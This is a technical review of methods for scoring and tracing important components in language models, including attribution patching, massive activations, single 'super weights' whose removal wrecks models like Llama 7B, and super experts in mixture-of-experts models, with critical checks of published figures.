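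A Taylor expansion is reliable only for small steps, and setting a value to zero is often a large step. The approximation is worst where the model's response is flat at first and steep further away, as with saturated attention. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that attribution patching misses such cases, and that a small attention weight α becomes large only after its underlying score rises by about ln(1/α). If a token receives 0.1% of a head's attention, its score has to rise by 6.9 before it receives half. The slope at the starting point predicts that this rise would increase the token's share by only 0.7 percentage points, about one-seventieth of the actual increase.

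Massive activations are another bad case for gradient-based scores, because of RMS normalisation. In the earlier example, setting two of them to zero made the token's other values nearly a hundred times larger when they reached the next block. A first-order expansion around the intact model predicts only a doubling, and adding the second-order term raises this to a tripling. A gradient-based score could therefore badly underrate the weight that produces the massive activation.

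### The choice of text and tokens

Every score except magnitude depends on the text used to compute it. Wang and colleagues removed half of Llama2-7B's weights with a version of Wanda, calibrated on either BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) or SIQA (questions about social situations). The model did better on each test when the calibration used that test's own data, scoring 73.8% rather than 71.9% on BoolQ and 46.5% rather than 43.0% on SIQA. These differences are small. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 256 questions, which would make the larger gap nine questions.

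The choice of tokens to score can matter far more. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, studied models that write out their reasoning on school maths problems before answering. The reasoning usually contains the answer, so the loss on the final answer tokens was close to zero, and removing most heads barely changed it. In one model with 1.5 billion parameters, one of the 336 heads received 97% of the total importance, which left the rest in a nearly arbitrary order.

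Mishra then removed the 40 lowest-ranked heads from this model. Accuracy was 27.6 percentage points lower when the ranking used answer tokens than when it used reasoning tokens. The difference was 32.2 points in a second model of the same size, but results for two models with 7 billion parameters varied too much to be conclusive. Mishra measured each head's importance by ablating it, so the poor rankings came from the choice of tokens, not from a Taylor approximation.

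### How well scores predict real removals

The most detailed recent comparison is for attribution patching. Zhang and Wang tested it on 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters, and checked the estimates for the five components with the largest true effects. The average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. It was 15% to 22% on the names task and 42% to 69% on factual recall. The names task used a natural swap of names, while the factual prompts replaced a real token with a random one. This difference may explain part of the gap.

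Despite these errors, the rankings were fairly accurate. On the names task in GPT-2, 19 of the 20 heads with the largest true effects were also in the estimated top 20. The remaining head, which detects repeated names, ranked 27th instead of 7th because its effect was underestimated by a factor of 4.4. Testing only the estimated top 20 with real ablations would have missed it.

Computing the curvature term takes one more backward pass and usually reduces the error. For Llama-3.1-8B on the names task, it cut the error from 19.8% to 8.4%. For Pythia-410M on the same task, the patch was too large a step, so the correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the step into five smaller ones reduced the error to 18%.

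Another remedy is to measure a few effects exactly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in an example with GPT-2, and that many components' errors on a given prompt had the same sign. They patched a small sample of components, took the median error and added it to all the remaining estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. Adding the same number to all the remaining estimates doesn't change their order, so this improves their accuracy more than their ranking.

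Estimated effects can match true effects closely in one model but not in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares them in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Other scores have done well in tests that compare very different components. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) scores the parts of five Pythia models by how strongly they interact with later parts, then removes some of them and measures the damage to perplexity. Within a layer, the average rank correlation between score and damage was 0.86 to 0.96 for interactions with feed-forward blocks and 0.72 to 0.86 for interactions with attention. The test used five components per layer, chosen to span the range of scores, which made them easier to rank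 than components with similar scores.

Neurons are harder to test because removing one usually does almost nothing. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) ranked the neurons in each layer of Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a score that takes little compute, then removed them in groups of 50 ranks across all layers because the effects of removing single neurons were too small to distinguish from noise. The correlation between score and change in loss was 0.71, and removing the top group changed the loss 159 times as much as removing groups in the middle. The score clearly separates the most important groups from typical ones, but the experiment can't show whether it ranks individual neurons correctly.

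Most single neurons may have no meaningful ranking to predict. Mishra ablated neurons in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and found a median effect of 0.000024 on the loss, below the 0.0001 that rounding errors could produce. Rankings of single neurons from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.06, compared with 0.78 for groups of 100 neurons.

Adding up the effects of removing single neurons didn't predict the effect of removing them as a group either. In 90% of Mishra's 50 groups of 100 neurons, the sum had the opposite sign to the group effect. Mishra attributes this to neurons cancelling each other out. However, the sums were negative for all 50 groups, and a small rounding bias repeated a hundred times could also produce that pattern. Neither explanation rules out a rare neuron or weight with an effect far above the noise, because these measurements describe the typical case.

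First-order estimates can remain useful for larger removals. In *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* (2026), a study of a model of atoms and their energies, the estimates grew less accurate as more blocks were removed but stayed strongly correlated with the actual changes, so they could still indicate which atomic configurations would change most, even when they gave the wrong amount.

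### Removing the largest weights

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, tested whether magnitude alone is enough to identify a vital weight. They set the two largest down-projection weights to zero in each of five fairly recent models. ARC-Easy, in the table below, is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | ARC-Easy before | ARC-Easy after |
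|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.92 | 8.92 | 82.3% | 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.51 | 9.51 | 74.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.96 | 11.96 | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 12.21 | 12.21 | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 24.08 | 24.04 | 85.9% | 85.8% |

Subramanian and colleagues say that perplexity changed by less than 0.1% in every model. Gemma's in fact changed by 0.17%, but that was a slight improvement, so it doesn't affect the conclusion.

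The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B have a magnitude of 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B. OLMo-1B is an older model that does collapse when it loses two weights, which Yu and colleagues located by activation tracing. The Wanda formula suggests how the smaller weight could matter more. A weight of 1.20 adds only 0.012 to its channel if its hidden unit is at 0.01, while a weight of 0.83 adds 415 if its hidden unit is at 500. These hidden-unit values are illustrative because the study doesn't report the real ones.

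Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the collapse caused by removing super weights does not occur in all language models. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that a model's largest weights can be unimportant. In five models, they chose which weights to remove by magnitude rather than by activation tracing, which they acknowledge may find critical positions that a magnitude ranking misses. Those models could still have super weights among the billions of weights left in place.

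## Tracing a persistent high activation back to a single weight

Activation tracing works backwards from a large activation, so it can find a vital weight that ranking weights by magnitude would miss. Tracing is practical because a few values in the residual stream are enormous, and these tend to appear suddenly in one layer and stay almost unchanged through most later layers.

### Which activations count as massive

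Sun and colleagues count an activation in the residual stream as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. These are the largest magnitudes they found at one layer of three models:

| Model | Largest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 100th | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477 | 157 | 10.6 | 0.2 |
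| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 47.1 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,015 | 468 | 303 | 90.8 | 0.3 |

The cutoff is obvious in LLaMA2-13B, where the second-largest value is 15 times the third. It is less clear in LLaMA2-7B. The fifth-largest value there is above 100 and nearly 800 times the median, but Sun and colleagues, who call their definition loose, count only the four largest.

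A model's massive activations occur in the same few channels regardless of the input text. These channels are 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B, 2100 and 4743 in LLaMA2-13B, and 2070 and 3398 in Mixtral.

The tokens with massive activations vary more from model to model. In LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the first token has them. LLaMA2-7B also has them on the first full stop or line break. Mistral-7B, Mixtral, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 and LLaMA2-70B have them on the first token, on delimiters such as commas and full stops, and on some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of". LLaMA2-70B also has them on some digits, for instance in dates.

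These values occur on so few tokens that averages hide them. A value of 2,557 on one token out of 4,096 adds only 0.6 to the channel's average, so a search has to record maxima instead.

Massive activations also differ from outlier features, which are whole channels with fairly large values on many tokens. Sun and colleagues looked for channels whose values exceed 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and on more than 6% of tokens, in over 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 such channels in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them held a massive activation.

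### From the spike to the weight

The procedure below combines the way Sun and colleagues locate massive activations with the way Yu and colleagues trace them to a weight.

1. Run the model on a short text. After every layer, record the largest magnitude in the residual stream, its token i and channel j, and the median magnitude.
2. Find the layer where the largest value jumps. Check that the value stays at the same token and channel in the following layers.
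3. Look up what the attention block and the feed-forward block of that layer each added to channel j of token i. If the channel went from 0.4 to 900 and attention added 0.6, the feed-forward block added 899.
4. In that feed-forward block, record the largest number going into the down-projection and the largest number coming out. Both should be on token i, and the output should be in channel j. Call the position of the input k.
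5. Take the weight in row j and column k of the down-projection as the candidate.
6. Multiply that weight by its input and check that the product accounts for most of the output.
7. Set the weight to zero and start again from step 1. Stop when the large spikes have gone.

The check in step 6 works because each output of the down-projection is a sum of weights times inputs. Write X for the inputs, W for the weights and Y for the outputs. If X(i, k) and W(j, k) are both far larger than the other inputs and weights, their product dominates the sum, so

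Y(i, j) ≈ X(i, k) × W(j, k)

Suppose the input is 500 and the weight is 1.7. Their product is 850, which is 95% of an output of 899, so this one weight accounts for nearly all of the spike.

Yu and colleagues skip the first three steps. They record the largest input and output of the down-projection in every layer at once and look for a layer where both are unusually large. This takes a single run on one prompt and requires no gradients or calibration set.

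Looking only at the two maxima can point to the wrong weight, because the largest input may not contribute the most to the largest output. For example, a hidden unit at 600 with a weight of 0.01 adds only 6 to the channel, while a hidden unit at 300 with a weight of 3 adds 900. A safer version of step 4 computes every product in the sum for Y(i, j) and ranks them, which takes only 11,008 multiplications for Llama 7B. The ranking also shows whether two hidden units both contribute heavily. With the maxima alone, the researcher would find the second unit only after removing the first.

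### Llama 7B and the order of the two numbers

In Llama 7B, the largest input to the down-projection stands out only in layer 2, counting from zero, where it belongs to hidden unit 7003. The output also spikes in layer 2, in channel 3968. The residual stream then carries a massive activation in that channel through the rest of the model. The candidate weight is therefore

`layers[2].mlp.down_proj.weight[3968, 7003]`

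which is the line of code that Yu and colleagues give for the Hugging Face version of the model.

One of the paper's figure captions swaps the row and the column. The row comes from the output spike and the column from the input spike. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) repeats this mistake when describing the method.

In Llama 7B this mistake is easy to notice, because the matrix has no row 7003 and the program stops with an error. It could go unnoticed in other models. Yu and colleagues found one of Llama 13B's super weights at [2231, 2278], in a matrix with 5,120 rows, so [2278, 2231] is also a valid address. A researcher who swapped the numbers would zero an unrelated weight, see no effect and perhaps conclude that the model has no super weight.

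Removing the weight also directly tests whether it creates the spike. When Yu and colleagues set it to zero in Llama 7B, the massive activation shrank by 75%. Zeroing a weight cannot change anything computed before it, so the block's output in that channel falls by exactly the product from step 6. The remaining quarter must come from other hidden units or other blocks.

A 75% drop shows that the weight is the main cause, but the stopping rule in step 7 is still vague. A value of 1,000 would fall to 250, which could still qualify as massive under Sun and colleagues' definition. Yu and colleagues repeat the process until the large maxima are "greatly suppressed", but they don't give a number. They list only this one weight for Llama 7B.

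### The directory of super weights

Yu and colleagues published the addresses they found in nine models. Layers count from zero.

| Model | Layer | Row (channel) | Column (hidden unit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 2 | 3968 | 7003 |
| Llama 13B | 2 | 2231 | 2278, 6939 |
| Llama 30B | 3 | 5633 | 12817, 17439 |
| Llama 30B | 10 | 5633 | 14386 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 2533 | 7890 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3 | 4743 | 7678 |
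| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 1 | 2070 | 7310 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 | 1764 | 1710, 8041 |
| OLMo-7B | 1 | 269 | 7467 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 269 | 8275 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 | 269 | 453 |
| OLMo-7B | 24 | 269 | 2300 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 2 | 525, 1113, 1693 | 808 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 4 | 525, 1113, 1693 | 2723 |

That makes 21 weights. In every model except Phi-3, all the super weights are in the same row, so they all write to one channel. Yu and colleagues also checked Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-chat, which were further trained to follow instructions, and found the weights at the same addresses as in the original models.

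"The Super Weight in Large Language Models" says that the super weight is always in an early layer, but OLMo-7B has one in layer 24 of 32. Apple's page about the research more accurately describes the layer as "typically" early. Image models are another reason to search the whole network. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations first appear at layer 13 in CLIP ViT-L, an image model with 24 layers.

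### Matching the addresses to the massive activations

The two studies have three models in common, so their results can be checked against each other. Sun and colleagues identified the channels from the residual stream, and Yu and colleagues from the down-projection.

| Model | Channels with massive activations | Layer where they appear, counting from 1 | Address of the super weight | Its layer, counting from 0 |
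|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415, 2533 | 2 | [2533, 7890] | 1 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100, 4743 | 4 | [4743, 7678] | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 2070 | 2 | [2070, 7310] | 1 |

In all three models, the super weight's row matches a channel with massive activations. A row chosen at random in LLaMA2-7B would match one of the two channels about once in 2,000 tries, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation. The match also confirms that the first number in the address is the row.

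The directory lists no weight for channels 1415 and 2100, which also have massive activations, so it accounts for the largest spike in each of the two LLaMA2 models but not for every spike.

The layer numbers look inconsistent only because the two papers count differently. Yu and colleagues use the numbering in the code, which starts at zero, while Sun and colleagues call the first layer's output layer 1. Some people instead count attention and feed-forward blocks separately. For a feed-forward block in `layers[n]`, the conversions are

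layer number counting from 1 = n + 1

block number counting from 1 = 2n + 2

The Llama 7B weight in `layers[2]` is thus in the third layer and the sixth block. When Hugging Face's software returns the residual stream as a list, entry 0 is the token vector before any layer has run, so the output of `layers[2]` is entry 3.

### A single weight or a whole neuron

Phi-3's six weights form a grid of three rows by two columns. Neuron 808 in layer 2 and neuron 2723 in layer 4 both write strongly to channels 525, 1113 and 1693. It is simpler to describe this as two important neurons than as six important weights that happen to line up.

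Llama 13B and OLMo-1B have the opposite arrangement, in which the weights connect two neurons in the same layer to one channel. Llama 7B has just one such weight, and removing it is enough to wreck the model even when the neuron's other 4,095 connections are left intact.

The right unit is the smallest one whose removal does as much damage as removing the larger unit that contains it. For Phi-3, a researcher could zero one of a neuron's three large weights, then all three, then the whole column. If zeroing the three weights does as much damage as zeroing the column, the neuron's other connections don't matter. If zeroing one weight does as much damage as zeroing all three, the neuron is too large a unit. Subramanian and colleagues repeated the removal in Phi-3 but zeroed all six weights at once, so their result can't distinguish these possibilities.

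*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces extreme down-projection outputs to a few experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing three of the 6,144 experts makes the text repetitive and uninformative. Wesel recorded the down-projection's inputs and outputs separately for each expert and found one candidate weight in each of the same three experts (expert 68 of layer 1, expert 92 of layer 2 and expert 82 of layer 3). Removing just these three weights also made the text incoherent. By Wesel's figures, the three experts hold about 0.046% of the model's weights, while the three single weights are 0.00000001%, so removing only those weights supports a much more specific claim.

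### Thresholds

An automatic search for spikes needs a rule for what counts as large. According to Wesel, the code from Yu and colleagues' project flags a layer if its down-projection has both an input and an output above 50.

Other researchers have had to adjust this by hand. Putzky, Genzel and colleagues (2026), in *Float8@2bits*, compress models by storing their weights in fewer bits, and they looked for super weights so that they could compress the layers containing them less aggressively. They used one run with a dummy prompt and chose a threshold for each model family:

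| Model family | Threshold |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-1, 7B to 30B | 50 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 50 |
| Qwen3, 8B to 32B | 200 |
| All others | Infinite |

An infinite threshold switches the search off, so the other models may still have super weights. LLaMA-2 7B is one of those models, and it is listed in the directory above. Putzky and colleagues also report a separate test in which treating LLaMA-2 7B's super-weight layers differently from the rest improved the compressed model.

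Their purpose also allows a rougher search than a study of individual weights does, because flagging a layer by mistake wastes only a little storage space. A researcher who flags the wrong weight when trying to explain a model's behaviour ends up with a wrong explanation.

A fixed threshold does not transfer well between models because their activations differ in scale. Sun and colleagues measured only four values above 50 in LLaMA2-13B's residual stream, two of them just barely, at 51.0 and 50.5, but at least 100 in Mixtral's. The same problem can arise in the down-projection. Comparing each spike with the median, as Sun and colleagues do, at least adjusts for the model's overall scale.

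The program can also miss a real source because it requires both the input and the output to pass the threshold. For example, an input of 40 and a weight of 3 contribute 120 to the output, but the program would not flag the weight because the input is below the threshold of 50.

This may be relevant to the spikes Wesel found in mixture-of-experts models. After Wesel removed the first candidates, spikes remained at either the input or the output of a down-projection but never at both, so the code found no further candidates. Wesel suspects that these spikes originate elsewhere in the model. That is possible for the input spikes, which come from the gate and up-projection matrices. But an output spike has to come from the sum of products in the down-projection itself (leaving aside any added constant), and ranking those products would show whether one weight dominates or many contribute.

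### False candidates

Activation spikes in both the input and output of the down-projection make a weight worth testing, but they don't show that the model depends on it. Every mixture-of-experts model Wesel tested had candidate weights, but removing them made only the Qwen3 model's output incoherent.

Some candidates depended on the prompt. Wesel first used the example sentence from the original code, "Apple Inc. is a worldwide tech company". When he then averaged the activations over 100 prompts about subjects such as maths, politics and sport, some of the spikes disappeared. Averaging is a good way to remove accidental spikes, but it can also hide rare ones. A spike of 1,000 that appears in 3 prompts out of 100 averages about 30, which is below the threshold. Counting how many prompts produce the spike would distinguish a weight that matters occasionally from one that never spikes.

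Some tokenizers can add a special marker at the start of every text, and including it can change which tokens have spikes. Sun and colleagues left the marker out of their main experiments. When they included it, the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B stayed at the same positions and in the same channels, but some of Mixtral's moved to the marker.

Spikes in the last layers may have a different cause from early ones. Massive activations shrink towards the end of the model because a late block adds a large value of the opposite sign. That block's down-projection will have a large output, and perhaps a large input, just like the one that created the massive activation. Step 2 can distinguish the two, because the value in the residual stream jumps at the source and falls where a later block cancels it.

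Wesel saw spikes in many experts in layer 47, the final layer of the Qwen3 model, but did not investigate them, because removing earlier weights was enough to make the output incoherent. Cancellation is one possible explanation for the spikes.

### The same positions in 1,000 texts

Subramanian and colleagues tested more systematically whether the choice of prompt matters. They ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 random samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and recorded which weight positions produced the largest spikes in the down-projections for each sample.

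| How often a position appeared | Number of positions |
|---|---|
| In all 1,000 samples | 9 |
| In at least half | 13 |
| In at least a fifth | 24 |
| At least once | 58 |

Each row includes the positions in the rows above it. Nine positions appeared in every sample, while the next most frequent appeared in only 63.3%. This set of nine had settled by about the hundredth sample, so a researcher doesn't need 1,000 texts to find the constant positions in this model, but a single text could also include some of the other 49.

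The evidence is limited to one model and one kind of text. The paper also describes its method inconsistently. The introduction mentions 20 samples, but the methods and results sections give 1,000. The limitations section says the check ranked weights by magnitude, but the methods section says it recorded activation spikes. If it did record spikes, the result is good evidence that they come from the model and not from a particular prompt.

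The check is weaker evidence about super weights. Subramanian and colleagues say that the nine positions confirm super weights as structural properties of the model, but the check sets no minimum size for a spike, so the largest entry in a list counts even if it is not unusual. The nine positions are spread over layers 1 to 12 of a 16-layer model, whereas Yu and colleagues list only two super weights in OLMo-1B, both in layer 1. At least seven of the nine are therefore not on that list, and Subramanian and colleagues removed only the two listed weights when they tested the effect of removing super weights from OLMo-1B.

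## What happens when the traced weights are removed

A researcher has to remove a traced weight to find out whether the model depends on it. Yu and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind on Llama 7B, where tracing leads to just one weight.

### One weight against 7,000

Yu and colleagues scored Llama 7B on two collections of text and seven question sets, without showing it any worked examples. They then repeated the tests with the super weight set to zero. As a control, they kept the super weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which are larger than the super weight. The last column below shows the results of a restoration test, described next. The guessing scores are calculated from the number of options in each test.

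| Test | Guessing | Intact | Super weight removed | 7,000 others removed | Super weight removed, activation restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 41.81% | 19.80% | 41.47% | 26.60% |
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 75.29% | 39.60% | 74.83% | 54.63% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 56.93% | 30.68% | 56.35% | 56.93% |
| LAMBADA | 0% | 73.51% | 0.52% | 69.88% | 12.79% |
| PIQA | 50% | 78.67% | 59.90% | 78.51% | 67.95% |
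| SciQ | 25% | 94.60% | 39.40% | 94.40% | 61.70% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 70.01% | 56.12% | 69.14% | 70.01% |
| Average accuracy | 29% | 70.11% | 35.14% | 69.22% | 50.09% |
| WikiText-2 perplexity | | 5.67 | 1,211.11 | 6.08 | 720.57 |
| C4 perplexity | | 7.08 | 763.65 | 7.57 | 476.23 |

Removing the super weight multiplied WikiText-2 perplexity by 214 and halved the average accuracy. Removing the 7,000 other weights raised perplexity by 7% and lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Removing the super weight raised the average loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) 77 times as much as removing the 7,000 others together.

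These numbers are striking, but Yu and colleagues overstate them in places. They write in the abstract that perplexity rises by three orders of magnitude, but a 214-fold increase is a little over two. They also write in the introduction that average accuracy effectively falls to zero. That is true only of LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage. On the six multiple-choice tests, the damaged model averaged 41%, compared with 33% for guessing.

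Removing the super weight made the model's writing incoherent. Given "My favorite condiment is", the intact model continued with mustard and a remark about the taste. Without the super weight, it produced a string of punctuation marks, Greek letters and a Chinese character.

The control shows that Llama 7B can lose large weights without collapsing. But Yu and colleagues picked the 7,000 weights by magnitude alone, so we can't tell how unusual the super weight is among weights that also have large inputs. Removing the weights with the highest Wanda scores would have been a stricter test.

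### Putting the massive activation back

Removing the super weight changes channel 3968 on every token, by a huge amount on the token with the massive activation and presumably by a small amount on the others. To test whether the huge change explains all the damage, Yu and colleagues set the weight to zero, restored the massive activation's original value at the layer where it first appears, and ran the later layers as normal. If the damage came entirely through the massive activation, the model should have recovered completely.

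Restoring the massive activation raised average accuracy from 35.14% to 50.09% according to the paper's table, or to 49.94% according to its text. The researchers use the figure in the text to calculate that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. They conclude that the activation explains only part of the weight's importance.

The 42% is probably too high. The restored model's HellaSwag and WinoGrande scores match the intact model's to the last digit, while on the other five tests it recovered between 17% and 43% of the lost accuracy. A model with a perplexity of 721 is unlikely to match the original exactly on one test, let alone two, so these two scores look like a copying error. Without them, the share of lost accuracy restored falls to 31%.

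The slightly different average in the text, 49.94%, doesn't solve the problem. If the other five scores are correct, the HellaSwag and WinoGrande scores must still add up to 125.9 to produce that average, compared with 126.9 for the intact model. These figures are from the November 2024 version, which Yu and colleagues revised in July 2025.

Perplexity data suggest an even smaller recovery. Restoring the activation lowered perplexity from 1,211 to 721, which is 41% of the way back to 5.67, but perplexity is the exponential of average loss, so it exaggerates changes at the high end. Measured by average loss, the restoration undid only about 10% of the damage on both WikiText-2 and C4. By either measure, restoring the activation helps but doesn't fix the model, though the size of the effect depends on the measure.

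After the researchers restore the massive activation, the only differences left in layer 2's output are in channel 3968, on the tokens they did not restore. Yu and colleagues suggest that these tokens account for the remaining damage.

Many small changes might add up to severe damage, or the test might have left out another large value. LLaMA2-7B, for example, can have massive activations on a second token as well as on the first. Yu and colleagues describe the super activation as a single number. If Llama 7B also has a second one and they restored only the first, the second would account for some of the "unexplained" damage. Restoring channel 3968 one token at a time would show which explanation is right, and restoring it on every token should return the model exactly to normal.

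### Which words the damaged model predicts

Yu and colleagues also measured how removing the super weight changed the models' predictions, averaged over 500 prompts from LAMBADA. Llama 7B gave "the" about twice its usual probability, the full stop about 5 times and the comma about 10 times. They call these stopwords, meaning very common tokens with little meaning. Most other words became less likely. OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern.

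One of their examples is the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is". The intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

They take this to mean that the super weight suppresses stopwords, and Apple repeats the interpretation in its summary of the research. But a top prediction of 9.0% means that the model has spread its probability over many tokens, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that almost all of it moves to stopwords. The nonsense after the condiment prompt also contained no ordinary stopwords.

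Any sufficiently severe damage might also raise the probability of stopwords, because common tokens such as "the" and the comma are the best guess for a model that can no longer use the context. Testing whether stopwords have a special connection with the super weight would require breaking the model in an unrelated way, matching the perplexity and comparing the predictions.

### Making the weight larger

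Setting a weight to zero tests only one alternative value. Yu and colleagues also multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3 and measured average accuracy on the same seven tests. In Llama 7B, accuracy stayed between roughly 69% and 70.5% for factors from about 0.5 to 3. So the model needs the weight, but still works when the weight's value is quite far off.

This fits with the experiments on LLaMA2-7B, where replacing the massive activations with their means did no harm. It also shows why an ablation result shouldn't be read as a measure of sensitivity, since removing the whole weight halves accuracy but removing half of it has almost no effect.

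Some of the larger factors slightly improved the models:

| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy with the best factor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 70.12% | 70.51% |
| Llama 13B | 72.39% | 72.49% |
| Llama 30B | 75.27% | 75.33% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.05% | 74.09% |

Yu and colleagues find it surprising that changing so few numbers should produce a consistent improvement. However, they chose each factor because it had the highest average on these same tests, and the best of several nearly equal scores will usually be slightly above the original by luck. Llama 7B's largest gain on any single test was 1.1 percentage points on WinoGrande, or about 14 questions if the set has 1,267, as in a later study. Choosing the factor on one set of questions and testing it on another would show whether the gains are real.

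The gain was larger in one compressed model. With Llama 7B's weights stored in 4 bits, in blocks of 64 by 64, amplifying the super weight raised accuracy from 66.19% to 67.54%. With blocks of 8 by 8, the gain was only 0.29 points.

### The same removal in other models

In July 2026, Subramanian and colleagues reported removing super weights from five models. They measured perplexity on WikiText-2 and accuracy on ARC-Easy and WinoGrande, where guessing would score about 25% and 50%, respectively.

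| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% | 61.6% → 49.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% | 67.5% → 62.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% | 73.5% → 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% | 75.3% → 49.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% | 73.9% → 48.2% |

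The intact models' perplexities differ from those of Yu and colleagues, who measured 5.25 for Mistral-7B on WikiText-2. A different scoring method, such as averaging over words instead of tokens, could explain this. The changes within each row are far too large for the scoring method to matter.

This is good evidence that the effect isn't peculiar to one laboratory's code or to the original Llama models. *Superweight Surgery*, an independent blog post, adds a smaller test on OLMo-1B. Removing just one of the model's two listed weights, at [1764, 1710] in layer 1, was enough to wreck the model, raising perplexity on a sample of WikiText from 17.4 to 2,884. A small trained patch later recovered most of the lost performance without relearning the old weight.

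OLMo-7B is the exception. Its perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, but it kept nearly three quarters of its margin over guessing on ARC-Easy. Subramanian and colleagues point out that a model can keep its multiple-choice accuracy after losing its ability to generate text. For each question, they took whichever of the four answers had the lowest perplexity as the model's choice. Suppose the intact model gives the tokens of the right answer an average probability of 1/10 and those of the wrong answers 1/20. If damage reduces these to 1/40,000 and 1/50,000, the model still gets the question right, although it would never generate any of the answers itself.

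That explains how accuracy can survive, but not why it survived in OLMo-7B and not in the other models. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that larger models have more spare capacity. But Mistral-7B is about the same size, and removing a single weight reduced its accuracy almost to chance.

Another possibility is that some of OLMo-7B's super weights were not removed. Yu and colleagues list four, all of which write to the same channel. If two of these were still in place, they may have produced part of the massive activation. Zeroing all four would be an easy way to test this.

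It also isn't entirely clear which two weights Subramanian and colleagues removed. They describe the OLMo addresses as the published ones in their results, but as the output of their own ranking by magnitude in their methods section.

The source of the addresses for the three Llama-3-8B weights is uncertain. Subramanian and colleagues credit them to Yu and colleagues, whose directory covers nine models but not Llama-3-8B, and Apple's copy of the directory doesn't include it either. The weights clearly matter, since removing them reduced the model to guessing, but the published directory isn't enough to repeat the test.

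In newer Llama models, the effect of removing the traced weights depends on how they were found. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest down-projection weights in Llama-3.2-1B and saw no effect. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* traced activation spikes in the same model to find four weights in layer 1, at [400, 1417], [698, 1417], [1159, 1417] and [2029, 1417]. With these removed, the model answered a simple equation by endlessly repeating fragments of words. Removing random weights left its answer unchanged.

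So Llama-3.2-1B could have vital weights even though removing its largest ones did no harm. The evidence is thin, because the published output covers only one question and includes no perplexity score. The labels on the results also refer to super weight "neurons", so the researchers may have removed the whole of neuron 1417 rather than four connections.

They ran the same test on LLaVA-V1.5-7B, which answers questions about images and whose language part is derived from Llama 2 7B. They traced two weights in layer 1, at [2533, 7890] and [1415, 7890]. The first is the published super weight of Llama 2 7B. The second writes to channel 1415, and the directory does not explain that channel's massive activations. Both weights belong to neuron 7890, so a single neuron probably produces the two largest spikes in Llama 2 7B. Without the two weights, LLaVA answered a question about a baseball player's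 number by repeating "Op" and "quin".

### Super experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, removing a whole expert is the natural next step up from removing a weight. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, has the most thorough tests of this. The researchers record the largest value that comes out of each expert's down-projection, and count an expert as a super expert if it meets three conditions:

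- Its largest output is above the 99.5th percentile for all experts in the model.
- That output is more than a tenth of the largest in the model.
- The expert is in a layer where massive activations form.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the three super experts have outputs of 744, 540 and 430, and the next expert has 63.5. Mixtral-8x7B has one super expert, with an output of 5,600, and the next expert has 302. With gaps this wide, the exact cutoff hardly matters, and the researchers found the same experts when they varied it for Qwen3, Mixtral and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They did not vary it for DeepSeek-R1, where the choice is closest. Its tenth super expert has an output of 67, just above the cutoff of 61.6.

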